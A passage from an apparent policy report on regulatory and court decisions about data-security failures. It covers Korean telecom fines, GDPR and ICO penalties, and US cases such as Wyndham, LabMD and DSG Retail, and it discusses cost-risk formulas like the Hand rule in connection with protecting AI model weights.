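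SK Telecom had missed other chances to prevent the theft. The attackers installed their software through an operating system flaw called DirtyCow. A warning and a patch had been available since October 2016, but SK Telecom installed a version with the flaw the following month and did not patch it until April 2025. In February 2022, more than three years before the theft, it confirmed that intruders had reached the subscriber database server, but it did not look for other malicious software or review who could connect to the server.

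The PIPC also criticised how SK Telecom had assigned responsibility for privacy. The company's chief privacy officer oversaw websites and apps but not the network infrastructure, and did not know how the company handled personal data there, so nobody responsible for privacy was in a position to ask why the keys were readable.

The PIPC put the case in its most serious category, but the fine was only about 3% of SK Telecom's quarterly revenue. TelecomTV reports that the company had already lost more than 800,000 customers and committed $514 million to rebuilding trust. These commercial losses probably gave SK Telecom a stronger reason to improve than the fine did. They arose because the victims were its own customers and could leave, whereas most people harmed by a stolen AI model would have no contract with the developer to cancel.

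SK Telecom could also offer its customers new SIM cards, each with a new key that makes the stolen one useless. Replacing millions of cards is slow and expensive, but it repairs the damage, and there is no equivalent remedy for stolen model weights. SK Telecom has challenged the fine in court.

### Coupang and KT

Two South Korean decisions from 2026 also concern secrets that give access to something else. Coupang, the country's leading online retailer, used a signing key to create tokens, which are digital passes that prove a customer has logged in. Anyone with the key could forge a token for any customer without a password. According to CyberInsider, a former employee who helped build Coupang's backup authentication system kept the key after leaving and used it between April and November 2025. The PIPC found that the intruder obtained data on about 37.5 million people.

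The Asia Business Daily's *Record Fine After 13-Hour 'Marathon' Review* reports that Coupang let staff view the key in readable form when their work did not require it, and did not promptly replace the key when the employee left in December 2024. Coupang also missed a sharp rise in requests because it used the same threshold for abnormal traffic on pages with personal information as on ordinary product pages, according to the technology reporter Chi-gyu Hwang. It discovered the intrusion only after the intruder sent a blackmail email and customers complained.

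Fortune's *South Korea fines Coupang record 409 million for data breach* (2026) reports that the regulator's chairperson, Kyung Hee Song, attributed the breach to negligent management rather than sophisticated hacking. That seems fair, because replacing a key when someone with access leaves is routine, and Coupang could have seen the risk without predicting a new kind of attack. The case also shows that an insider can remain a threat after leaving the company.

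The PIPC fined Coupang 423.6 billion won for the breach, or roughly 1.4% of the sales on which it based the fine. The legal maximum was 3%. Reports put the total fine at 624.7 billion won, but about a third of that was for collecting people's browsing activity without consent. From 11 September 2026, Korean law allows fines of up to 10% in some cases, including leaks that affect more than 10 million people. Coupang said it would take legal action over the decision.

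KT, the operator that had encrypted its SIM keys since 2014, still received a fine of 53.979 billion won in July 2026. The PIPC (2026) found that criminals had attacked it through femtocells, small base stations that KT installs in homes and businesses to improve the signal. The criminals copied login credentials from lost femtocells onto their own devices, connected to KT's network for almost a year, and intercepted the codes that confirm mobile payments. KT's femtocell credentials were valid for ten years, and KT had not restricted the internet addresses femtocells could connect from, so it accepted connections even from abroad.

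The KT breach exposed data on 16,647 subscribers, of whom 368 lost about 240 million won in total. The fine was about 225 times that loss, or about 3.2 million won per person affected, compared with about 5,800 won at SK Telecom and 11,300 won at Coupang. The number of victims therefore explains little of the difference between these penalties. Korean fines depend on revenue, and the PIPC stressed that KT's customers had lost money, unlike the victims of many earlier breaches.

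### The decisions side by side

The table below adds seven decisions to these four. The fines on British Airways and Marriott were the UK's first large ones under the GDPR, and both are larger than the Capita penalty. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *CAPITA PLC* page lists them at about €22 million and €20.5 million. The ICO fined the software supplier Advanced and the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2025. It issued six GDPR fines that year, up from two in 2024, according to Slaughter and May (2026). A court imposed the Australian penalty at the regulator's request, and the Irish and French data protection authorities made the decisions in their countries.

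| Organisation and year of decision | What was exposed | Main failure | Guidance or other benchmark, and what the organisation knew | People affected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways, 2020 | Payment card and contact details | Remote access without MFA | Some protections were available in Microsoft software it already used | More than 400,000 | £20 million |
| Marriott, 2020 | Hotel guest records | Weak monitoring of databases and powerful accounts | Did not discover the intruder until 2018, four years after the attack began | 339 million guest records | £18.4 million |
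| Meta, 2024 | Social media passwords | Passwords stored in readable form | Accepted practice is never to store passwords this way | Hundreds of millions worldwide, by its own 2019 estimate | €91 million |
| Advanced, 2025 | Health and care records | MFA on some systems but not all | Already used MFA on many other systems | 79,404 | £3.07 million |
| 23andMe, 2025 | Ancestry, family and health information | No compulsory MFA for customers | Had dismissed a claim of data theft as a hoax | 155,592 in the UK | £2.31 million |
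| SK Telecom, 2025 | SIM authentication keys | Keys unencrypted; networks not separated | Rivals' encryption; 2016 repair; intruder seen in 2022 | 23.2 million | 134.8 billion won |
| Australian Clinical Labs, 2025 | Medical test and payment data | Weak security in a newly acquired business | Did not find the weaknesses before the purchase | About 223,000 | A$5.8 million |
| LastPass, 2025 | Customer details and encrypted vaults | Work vaults open on personal devices; linked accounts | ICO and NCSC guidance on personal devices and separate passwords | 1.6 million in the UK | £1.23 million |
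| Free and Free Mobile, 2026 | Subscriber and bank account details | Weak login checks for remote staff; poor detection | Regulator considered the missing measures basic | 24 million contracts | €42 million |
| Coupang, 2026 | Customer and delivery details | Signing key readable and not replaced | Knew that an employee with access had left | 37.5 million | 423.6 billion won for the breach |
| KT, 2026 | Phone identifiers and payment codes | Femtocell credentials valid for ten years from any address | Customers' complaints of fraud revealed the intrusion | 16,647 | 54 billion won |

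### Which patterns hold up

In almost every case, the organisation had left out a measure that was already well known. Regulators have not had to decide whether a company should have invented a new defence, or bought one that only a few specialists used. When the PIPC (2026) sanctioned three smaller businesses in July 2026, it gave the same kind of basic advice, urging organisations to limit which internet addresses can connect to their systems and to improve how users prove their identity.

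It is harder to show that these measures were cheap. Installing an available patch or replacing a signing key costs little compared with the revenue of SK Telecom or Coupang, and the ICO concluded that none of the measures British Airways lacked would have been excessively expensive. But regulators seldom give cost figures, and some remedies were large projects. LastPass did not finish giving company phones to all its staff until 31 December 2024, more than two years after the attack, and the ICO treated the infringement as lasting until then.

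MFA was missing or incomplete at British Airways, Advanced and 23andMe. Advanced had introduced MFA widely, but the attackers entered through a customer account that lacked it. When a company protects most points of entry, it shows that it understands the risk and can afford the measure, which makes the remaining gap harder to justify. Even so, having MFA does not guarantee compliance. LastPass had it, but the attacker got around it and the ICO found the company's measures insufficient.

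Ignoring warnings makes a company's case much worse, as it did for Capita and SK Telecom. But regulators can find against a company without such warnings, as the ICO did with LastPass based on general guidance. Warnings may also be easier to recognise afterwards. 23andMe's dismissal of a genuine claim as a hoax looks careless now, but companies receive many false claims, and a fair assessment would depend on how it normally checked them. The confirmed intruder at SK Telecom in 2022 is much stronger evidence because it needed no interpretation.

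The role of suppliers varies more from case to case. The attacker reached British Airways through the account of a supplier's employee, and Australian Clinical Labs had relied too heavily on an outside security provider. Advanced and Capita were suppliers themselves, and the ICO fined them directly. The common factor in these cases is control over access. The ICO held LastPass responsible for an attack through a film-streaming program on a private computer, because LastPass had chosen to let that computer open the work vault. The PIPC held KT responsible for devices in other people's homes, because KT owned them and approved their connections. A developer that installs model weights on a customer's premises could expect a regulator to ask who controls access there.

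Regulators expect more of organisations that have greater resources or hold more sensitive data. The ICO mentioned LastPass's "significant technical and financial resources" and required particularly robust measures because customers trusted it with their passwords. But penalties do not rise steadily with the sensitivity of the data. LastPass paid about 75 pence for each person affected, compared with £2.10 at Capita, largely because its encryption had protected the most sensitive data. The size of a fine appears to depend more on what data a thief can use than on what data was stolen.

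The attacker's skill has a limited effect on a regulator's decision. The ICO accepted that the attack on LastPass was highly sophisticated, which helped the company because its degree of responsibility was then treated as neutral instead of as a reason to increase the fine. The ICO still found that LastPass had broken the law. The attacker also entered the engineer's computer through a flaw that was already public, which doesn't fit well with the description of the attack as highly sophisticated. A capable attacker may choose an easy route, so the attacker's skill and the quality of the defence need to be assessed separately.

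### What the published decisions leave out

All but one of the decisions in the table followed a detected intrusion. The exception is the decision against Meta, which found the readable passwords on its own internal systems in 2019 and reported them. The Irish regulator fined Meta even though there was no sign that outsiders had obtained the passwords. Such cases are uncommon because a regulator is unlikely to learn about a weakness that has caused no visible harm.

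Discovering a theft often depends on luck. Singapore's regulator learned of a breach at the travel agency Air Sino-Euro from an online news article, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore PDPC fines travel agency for data breach* (2026). It later fined the agency 47,000 Singapore dollars over the theft of data on 336,759 people. The PIPC began investigating KT after reports of fraudulent payments, and LG Uplus after an article in a hacking magazine. A thief who copied data quietly and neither sold it nor asked for a ransom might never have been noticed.

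Researchers call this a selection effect, meaning that the cases that become visible are not typical of all cases. If nine in ten fined companies lacked complete MFA, but so did nine in ten companies that never suffered a breach, the figures would not be evidence that the gap leads to breaches. The decisions can show that regulators regard incomplete MFA as a failing, but not how much it raises the chance of a breach.

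Organisations can also influence which cases are visible. The PIPC found malicious software on 38 of KT's servers but could not establish what had happened on them, because the relevant network logs were no longer available. KT had known about infected servers since March 2024 without reporting them, and had deleted logs from ten of them in April 2025. LG Uplus had reinstalled or removed affected servers before the PIPC could examine them. The PIPC has asked for prosecutors or police to look into both companies' conduct. It also wants penalties for destroying evidence before an investigation starts, which the current law does not cover.

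Lawful precautions may have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Kerr-Shaw, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Recent ICO Data Breach Enforcement*, advise companies to compare their security with NCSC guidance and to consider legal privilege for internal security documents. Privilege lets a company withhold some communications with its lawyers. Capita's penetration tests were the strongest evidence against it. If more companies could keep such reports confidential, regulators would have to rely more on general guidance and hindsight.

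Cases that a regulator investigated and closed because security was adequate would be especially valuable, since they would show how much security is enough. Regulators rarely make this reasoning public because when they find no violation, they usually have no decision to publish. The absence of a fine doesn't mean that security was adequate. The ICO found that the Post Office had failed to take appropriate measures before it leaked details of people caught up in its accounting scandal, but issued only a reprimand. According to a bulletin from Digital Health and Care Wales (2025), the ICO considered the leak "not egregious".

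Courts and tribunals provide some of the missing examples, such as the Australian decision in favour of a technical college. In another, *2018두56404 과징금부과처분취소* (2021), the Supreme Court of Korea dismissed the regulator's appeal over an earlier fine on KT. These judgments exist only when an organisation has the money and the will to contest a decision, so they are not a typical sample either.

### Studies of larger samples

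A dozen well-known cases cannot show what usually happens, so some researchers have analysed GDPR fines in bulk. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) examined decisions from the law's first years and found that Article 32 was the third most frequently cited article, so security failures were a common reason for enforcement from the start. It also found that fines varied considerably between countries, so it is risky to predict a penalty in one country from decisions in another.

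Most of the fines in an earlier study, *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020), fell between about €400 and €163,000. The famous cases are far outside that range. The study reports a coefficient of 1.52 for decisions that cited Article 32 and describes it as a fine about 1.5% higher than in other decisions. That percentage is doubtful because the study appears to have analysed the logarithms of the fines. If these were natural logarithms, the coefficient would mean that citing Article 32 went with a fine about 4.6 times as large (e^1.52 ≈ 4.6). Either way, this is a correlation in an early sample, and the fines in security cases may have been higher because those cases involved larger companies or more victims.

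Other researchers have read the decisions for their reasoning. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes two such studies. Presthus and Sønslien analyzed the content of 277 sanctions, and Mantelero and Esposito examined 700 decisions and documents from six authorities. Fines were the most studied subject in the review's sample. Only one paper had collected data on court cases, mostly basic features such as who the parties were. Researchers therefore know much more about what regulators impose than about how well their decisions survive a challenge.

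The available data has grown since then. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker now lists 3,059 fines, and Capita plc's ranks 49th. Only 28 are from the UK, and these cover every kind of violation, so there are too few UK security cases for a reliable statistical model. A larger database of fines would still have the selection effect, because it would include only organisations that a regulator had decided to fine. To estimate how often a given level of security satisfies a regulator, researchers would also need data on investigations that ended without a penalty.

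## When have courts overturned or limited these judgments?

Companies can ask a court or tribunal to review a regulator's decision, and judges have overturned or limited several well-known findings about security. They have required regulators to give fair notice of what the law demands, write orders specific enough to obey, prove their facts, treat similar organisations alike, and judge security as it stood before the attack. They have seldom objected to a general standard such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

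### Fair notice: FTC v. Wyndham

Hackers broke into the network of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords, and had no firewalls at critical points between its hotels, its corporate network and the internet.

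Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case. The FTC had never published a rule saying what security a hotel company needed, so Wyndham argued that it had not received the fair notice the US Constitution guarantees. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected this argument in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015).

The court reasoned that how much notice a company is owed depends on whose reading of the law is being enforced. If an agency enforces its own interpretation of a regulation, a company may be entitled to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". But Wyndham had argued that the FTC had no interpretation that courts should follow. Judges would therefore apply the statute directly, and Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fail the statute's test, which weighs injury against benefits. The court accepted that this test would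 leave some borderline cases unclear.

Wyndham's case was not borderline. The FTC alleged that firewalls were missing, not just weak. After the second attack at the latest, Wyndham should have seen that a court might find its security inadequate. The FTC had also published a 2007 guide for businesses that recommended many of the missing measures, and had brought complaints against other companies over similar failings.

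The ruling let the FTC enforce a general standard without first writing detailed rules. It did not establish that Wyndham had broken the law, because at that stage the court had to assume the FTC's allegations were true. Wyndham settled in December 2015, paying no fine but accepting 20 years of obligations, including annual audits of its card security.

Capita's complaint about legal certainty would probably have failed under this reasoning, because the NCSC had recommended tiering five years before the attack. A company breached by a new method of attack, with no guidance or earlier incident to warn it, would have a much better argument.

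### Specific orders: LabMD v. FTC

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. Its main remedy is a cease and desist order, which governs the company's future conduct and can lead to penalties if the company violates it. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit limited what such an order can contain.

LabMD was a laboratory that tested for cancer. Around 2005, someone broke company policy by installing LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The manager's documents folder was open to other users of the file-sharing network, which had two to five million people online at any given time. From July 2007 to May 2008, the folder contained a 1,718-page file with the personal information of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes.

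Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused and removed LimeWire. The following year, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file. In 2013 the FTC brought a complaint that criticised LabMD's security as a whole, including its staff training, risk assessment and monitoring, and not only its use of LimeWire. The FTC's later order, lasting at least 20 years, required LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

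The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, but it struck down the FTC's order because it did not tell LabMD to stop doing anything in particular. The court worried that if the FTC later accused LabMD of violating the order, the two sides' experts might disagree about whether a reasonable security programme needed a certain measure. A judge could not punish LabMD for leaving out a measure that the order had never mentioned. If the judge added that measure to the order, and then had to do the same after later disputes, the court would end up designing LabMD's security. Dechert's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific* quotes the court's statement that the order "effectually charges the district court with managing the overhaul".

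As a further reason, the court suggested that penalising someone for violating an imprecise order might deny them due process, the constitutional right to fair legal treatment, according to WBK's *Eleventh Circuit Invalidates FTC Cease and Desist Order Requiring “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Measures*.

A narrower order might have survived. The Eleventh Circuit wrote that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. That order would have been enforceable, but it would have done little about the other weaknesses the FTC had found.

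*Wyndham* and *LabMD* can be reconciled because a general standard can be clear enough to judge conduct that falls far below it, yet too vague for a court to enforce as an order backed by penalties. In response to *LabMD*, the FTC's orders from 2019 still required a comprehensive programme but added specific measures aimed at the failings in each complaint, such as encryption, access controls and annual staff training. The *LabMD* ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, although Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* noted that it might affect many FTC orders, including some unrelated to data security.

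### How probable must "likely" harm be?

The FTC must show actual or likely injury, and courts have not settled whether exposing personal data is enough. LabMD also raised this question, because nobody had shown that any of the 9,300 people affected had suffered identity theft.

The FTC's administrative law judge, who hears cases within the agency, dismissed the complaint in 2015 because the FTC had not proved actual or probable injury. The commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016. They found that the disclosure itself had harmed people's privacy, and that exposing the file to millions of LimeWire users was likely to cause substantial injury even if nobody misused it.

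The second ground depended on the meaning of "likely". The commissioners took it to mean a "significant risk", as HealthBlawg (2016) reports, and held that a practice could be unfair even when injury was improbable, if the possible injury was large enough. This is close to calculating expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $100 million and a 50% chance of losing $2 million both have an expected loss of $1 million, so a regulator using that measure would treat them alike. If "likely" means "probable", the FTC might be able to act on the second risk but not the first.

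The commissioners also relied on the law's purpose. According to IAPP's *US appeals court narrows FTC's unfair standard in LabMD case*, they reasoned that the FTC has a preventive role and need not wait until thieves have harmed consumers.

LabMD, which had stopped operating by then, asked the Eleventh Circuit to suspend the order during its appeal. The court agreed in November 2016 and doubted both grounds for it. The court considered it unreasonable to equate "likely" with "significant risk", and would not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC Order Against LabMD*). On privacy, it pointed to the FTC's own 1980 policy statement, which says that substantial injury usually involves money or "[u]nwarranted health and safety risks" (reproduced in Dissent (2016), *Court grants stay in FTC v. LabMD*).

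The court's argument from ordinary language is strong. Few people would call an event with a 1% chance likely, and Congress could have written "creates a significant risk of" if it had meant that. The FTC argues that a law meant to prevent injury works badly if it ignores the worst injuries because they are rare. The statute gives this view some support. It separately requires the FTC to weigh injury against benefits, and the Third Circuit said in *Wyndham* that this weighing considers both the probability and the expected size of harm. But the FTC must show that injury is likely before the weighing begins, so the weighing does not remove that requirement.

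The 2016 order was provisional, and the court only had to decide whether LabMD had raised a serious legal question. Wiggin and Dana's *The LabMD Decision Reins in the FTC's Authority* explains that the final judgment left the matter open because the vagueness of the FTC's order was enough to decide the case. The dispute therefore still matters for any improbable but catastrophic harm, including one that might follow the theft of an AI model. Deaths or injuries would fit the 1980 policy statement much better than the loss of privacy in the LabMD case did, so the FTC's main obstacle would be their low probability. That would be less of an obstacle under European law because Article 32 sets no minimum probability.

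### Clear rules and consistent penalties: M.D. Anderson v. HHS

The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center lost three unencrypted devices in 2012 and 2013. A thief took a laptop from a faculty member's home, and a trainee and a visiting researcher each lost a USB drive. The devices held health information on almost 35,000 people. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the privacy rules for medical records, imposed penalties of $4,348,000.

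HHS relied partly on a rule that required organisations to "implement a mechanism" to encrypt electronic health information. M.D. Anderson had a policy requiring encryption, gave employees a tool for encrypting portable devices, trained them to use it, and had a system for encrypting email. In *M.D. Anderson v. HHS* (2021), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that these measures were a mechanism. The rule did not require organisations to encrypt every device or to make sure that the mechanism never failed, although the government could have written one that did.

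The court also rejected the finding that M.D. Anderson had unlawfully disclosed the information. HHS's definition of disclosure used verbs such as "release" and "transfer", which the court read as deliberate acts, so a theft did not qualify. HHS had also not proved that anyone outside the organisation received the information.

A regulator applying Article 32 would have had an easier case against M.D. Anderson. Article 32 requires "appropriate" security, which covers how thoroughly an organisation applies a measure, so a regulator could object to incomplete encryption just as the ICO fined Advanced for incomplete MFA. HHS had relied on a specific rule and was bound by its exact wording.

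The court also ruled against HHS for treating similar cases inconsistently. M.D. Anderson pointed out that HHS had imposed no penalty on Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, after a burglar stole an unencrypted laptop with information on more than 33,000 patients. HHS replied that it judged each case on its own facts. The court held that an agency cannot use the complexity of individual cases to excuse irrational distinctions between similar ones. HHS could have treated the two organisations differently if it had given a good reason.

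The penalty was also too high. The statute capped penalties for this kind of violation at $100,000 a year, but HHS applied a cap of $1.5 million. The government conceded during the appeal that it could defend no more than $450,000, about a tenth of what it had imposed. The court vacated the whole penalty and sent the matter back to HHS.

Companies would struggle to use this argument against many of the decisions described earlier, because they rarely learn of similar cases that ended without a penalty.

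### Claims about security: SEC v. SolarWinds

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors and has no general power to decide whether a company's security is adequate. It tried to address security indirectly after an attack on SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to the company's Orion product, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown.

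Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the case in July 2024. The SEC had argued that poor cybersecurity violated a law requiring companies to keep "internal accounting controls". Engelmayer held that those words refer to financial accounting, such as checks that a company records its transactions correctly. Under the SEC's reading, the agency could have supervised almost anything a company did to protect its assets, including its password policies.

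Engelmayer also dismissed the SEC's claims about several kinds of public statement. He found that press releases and podcasts praising the company's commitment to security were too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and that the risk warnings SolarWinds issued before the attack were adequate. He also found that the SEC relied on hindsight and speculation in calling the company's first announcements about the attack misleading, because SolarWinds issued them within days, while it was still learning what had happened.

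The surviving fraud claims concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, in which the company said it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required. The SEC alleged that internal messages and assessments showed long-standing failures in both areas. SolarWinds' statements were specific and factual, so a court could use evidence to judge whether they were true without deciding what level of security was appropriate.

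No court decided whether the company's statements about its security were false. The SEC and the defendants agreed to end the case in November 2025, with no penalty or admission, and the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The 2024 ruling came from one trial judge and does not bind other courts, but it shows that a regulator without power over a company's security may still be able to act on what the company says about it.

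### Who has to prove that security was appropriate?

When evidence is missing, the side with the burden of proof often loses. Lost records therefore hurt an organisation that must prove its security was good, but help it if the regulator or victim must prove that security was poor.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in C-340/21, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), on a claim arising from the 2019 attack on Bulgaria's tax agency. The attackers published data on more than six million people. One of those people sought about €510 in compensation for fearing that criminals might misuse the data. The Bulgarian court that first heard the claim dismissed it, partly because the claimant had not shown what the agency should have done differently.

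The Court of Justice agreed with its Advocate General that a breach alone does not prove a violation. The GDPR lets organisations show that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every successful attack proved that they were not. But the Court placed the burden of proof on the organisation, because the GDPR's accountability principle requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. A claimant therefore does not have to identify the missing measure, which an outsider could rarely do.

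The national court must then examine the organisation's measures themselves, identifying the risks of the processing and their possible consequences and deciding whether the measures suited those risks. An expert report is neither always necessary nor always sufficient. The Court also held that an organisation does not escape liability for compensation merely because criminals caused the breach, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

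A much smaller incident led to C-687/21, *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024). An employee of a German electronics shop handed an appliance bought on credit to another customer who had jumped the queue, along with the buyer's contract, which included income and bank details. The shop recovered everything within about half an hour, apparently before anyone had read the papers. The Court held that the employee's mistake alone did not prove that the shop's measures were inappropriate, though it could be evidence of a failing. The buyer could not obtain compensation for a purely hypothetical risk of misuse.

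Both judgments concerned compensation claims. The accountability principle also applies when a regulator investigates, but a large fine resembles a punishment, and an organisation facing one can claim stronger procedural protection. The regulator may therefore not be able to impose a fine simply because the organisation failed to prove its case. UK courts may consider recent EU judgments but need not follow them. The Upper Tribunal held in *Doorstep Dispensaree Ltd v the Information Commissioner* (2023) that the balance of probabilities, not the stricter criminal standard, applies to disputed facts in an appeal against an ICO fine.

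### Judging without hindsight: DSG Retail

The ICO security decision that courts have examined in most detail concerns DSG Retail, which ran the electronics chain Currys PC World. Between July 2017 and April 2018, attackers installed malicious software on about 5,300 of its tills and copied details from 5.6 million payment cards. They also accessed about 18.5 million other records, including names, addresses and failed credit checks. In January 2020 the ICO fined DSG £500,000, the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998. That Act still governed the case and already required "appropriate technical and organisational measures".

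The ICO listed ten security failings at DSG Retail. During the appeal, it dropped one and narrowed several others, conceding that some of its reasons had been wrong. *DSG Retail Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2023), a First-tier Tribunal decision originally issued in July 2022, upheld only the findings about software patches and administrator passwords.

The tribunal considered DSG's security as a whole and asked what the company could rationally have thought appropriate in mid-2017. DSG was already carrying out a large security upgrade and had chosen to improve its online shop before its tills. An expert witness thought it reasonable to start with the online shop because most British payment cards already had chip-and-pin protection. The tribunal concluded that the ICO had to some extent substituted its own judgement for DSG's without all the information DSG had, and suggested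 that outside experts might have helped.

Several of the tribunal's findings bear on methods that the ICO later used against Capita. The ICO had cited Microsoft's 2014 advice to separate tills from the rest of the network. The tribunal accepted expert evidence that few companies followed this advice because it was complex and expensive, so DSG had not broken the law by not following it. Published guidance may therefore not be enough to show that a measure is proportionate. The ICO's case against Capita on tiering might have been stronger with evidence of how many similar companies had adopted it.

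The tribunal was also cautious about penetration tests. Testers had examined two tills and a laptop in May 2017, and the ICO treated their report as representative of DSG's whole network, although the testers had warned in it against doing so. The ICO had inferred that firewalls were missing or unreliable, but the tribunal found it more likely that someone had turned them off for the test.

The tribunal also did not accept DSG's later repairs as evidence of earlier failings. A DSG witness said that the company had acted quickly after the attack because "the platform was on fire". By then it knew which weaknesses the attackers had used, and fixing them was common sense. This reasoning undermines the ICO's argument that Capita, having run Microsoft's script during its recovery, could have introduced tiering earlier.

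The finding that DSG had failed to patch properly was upheld because it did not depend on hindsight. After installing a critical patch that Microsoft issued in 2014, companies had to delete old administrator passwords from a place where ordinary users could read them. DSG had not done this second step. It learned of the problem from the May 2017 test, a DSG manager raised it internally in November, and another test found it again the following year. The attackers very probably used one of those passwords.

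DSG had outsourced the work to a reputable contractor, but the First-tier Tribunal held that DSG remained accountable. It also found no evidence that anyone at DSG had assessed this risk and decided to accept it. By contrast, the tribunal respected DSG's use of outdated Java software on its tills as an exercise of judgement, because the company had discussed it with security specialists and tried to make it safer. A company can therefore defend postponing a measure if it recorded its reasons, but not if it never addressed the warning.

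The tribunal reduced the fine to £250,000. Its starting point was an earlier ICO penalty of the same amount against Yahoo. The Yahoo breach had affected about 500 million people but no financial data. DSG's breach affected far fewer people, but the company's failing had lasted longer and had contributed to the loss of financial data.

### What the duty covers, and where DSG's fine stands

DSG appealed again, mainly over the payment cards. For most cards, the attackers had obtained only the number and expiry date. DSG could link a card number to a customer through its other records, but the attackers might not have been able to. DSG argued that the numbers were not personal data in the attackers' hands, so it had no duty to protect them from people who could not link them to customers.

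The Upper Tribunal accepted this argument in *DSG Retail Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2024). It also found that the lower tribunal had called the violation "serious" without first establishing the applicable standard and how far DSG had fallen below it. It set aside the £250,000 fine and sent the case back. In *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal DSG Retail Ltd ruling* (2024), the ICO welcomed one part of the ruling, the confirmation that the duty is anticipatory, so an organisation violates it by failing to take appropriate precautions even if no attack follows.

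The ICO appealed only on the scope of the security duty, and won. The Court of Appeal held in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026) that information is personal data if the organisation holding it can identify the person, and that the organisation must protect it even if an attacker could not identify them. The Act defined "personal data" once, and the judges saw no reason to read it more narrowly in the security principle.

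The court also considered what DSG's reading would allow. A hospital that stored records under code numbers, for example, would have no duty to protect them from a ransomware gang that could not match the numbers to patients, even though those patients could suffer badly if the gang deleted the records. DSG objected that a wider duty would be a burden, but the court thought the difference small, because even the narrower reading would require an organisation to work out whether any attacker could identify people by combining the data with other sources. That possibility is often impossible to rule out.

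The attacker's abilities do not determine whether the duty exists, but they still matter when a regulator decides how much security was needed and how serious a failing was. The Court of Appeal described the duty as one to take proportionate steps, "not to guarantee a particular outcome", and said that an organisation must assess risks and choose its measures "prospectively". This supports the First-tier Tribunal's refusal to use hindsight and carries more authority, because First-tier Tribunal decisions do not bind later tribunals.

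| Date | Decision-maker | Fine | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | ICO | £500,000 | Ten failings |
| July 2022 | First-tier Tribunal | £250,000 | Patches and administrator passwords only |
| September 2024 | Upper Tribunal | Set aside | Errors about personal data and seriousness |
| February 2026 | Court of Appeal | None set | Duty covers data that attackers cannot link to a person |

The Court of Appeal did not restore either fine, and it said it was not deciding whether DSG's measures were appropriate or whether any penalty was justified. On the day of the judgment, almost eight years after the attack ended, DSG still had no final penalty, and the ICO (2026) said that the case would return to the First-tier Tribunal "at a later date". That tribunal must now apply the wider definition of the duty. It must also measure how far DSG fell short before it can call the failing serious,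 because the ICO did not challenge that part of the Upper Tribunal's ruling.

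## Can the balance of cost and risk be calculated?

The ICO weighed Capita's costs against the risk without using figures. Judges, lawyers, economists and safety regulators have tried to make this weighing more exact. Their formulas all compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, but they differ in whose harm counts and how far the cost may exceed that harm.

### The Hand rule

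The best-known formula comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour, and six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

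The barge's owner claimed compensation, so a federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner had also been careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that no general rule could settle when an owner may leave a barge unattended. The answer depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is liable if:

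B < P × L

Hand said only that the algebra would "possibly" make the idea clearer, and he put no numbers into it. He reasoned in words that the wartime harbour was crowded, the January days were short, and crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry, but that an attendant also had to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

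The formula has a weakness if we apply it literally, because few precautions remove a risk completely. Suppose a company's customer database has an 8% chance of a breach each year, and a breach would cost £10 million. P × L is then £0.8 million a year, so the company would seem to need any control that costs less than that. But a control that costs £0.6 million a year and lowers the chance to 3% would cost more than the £0.5 million of expected loss it prevents.

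### The Sedona test

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), written by a working group of a US legal research institute, avoids this problem by comparing an organisation's existing security with the security it would have after adding or changing a control. The existing security is unreasonable if:

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is again the burden, P the probability of harm and H its magnitude. Subscript 1 refers to the existing security and subscript 2 to the alternative. The left side is the added burden, and the right side is the reduction in expected harm.

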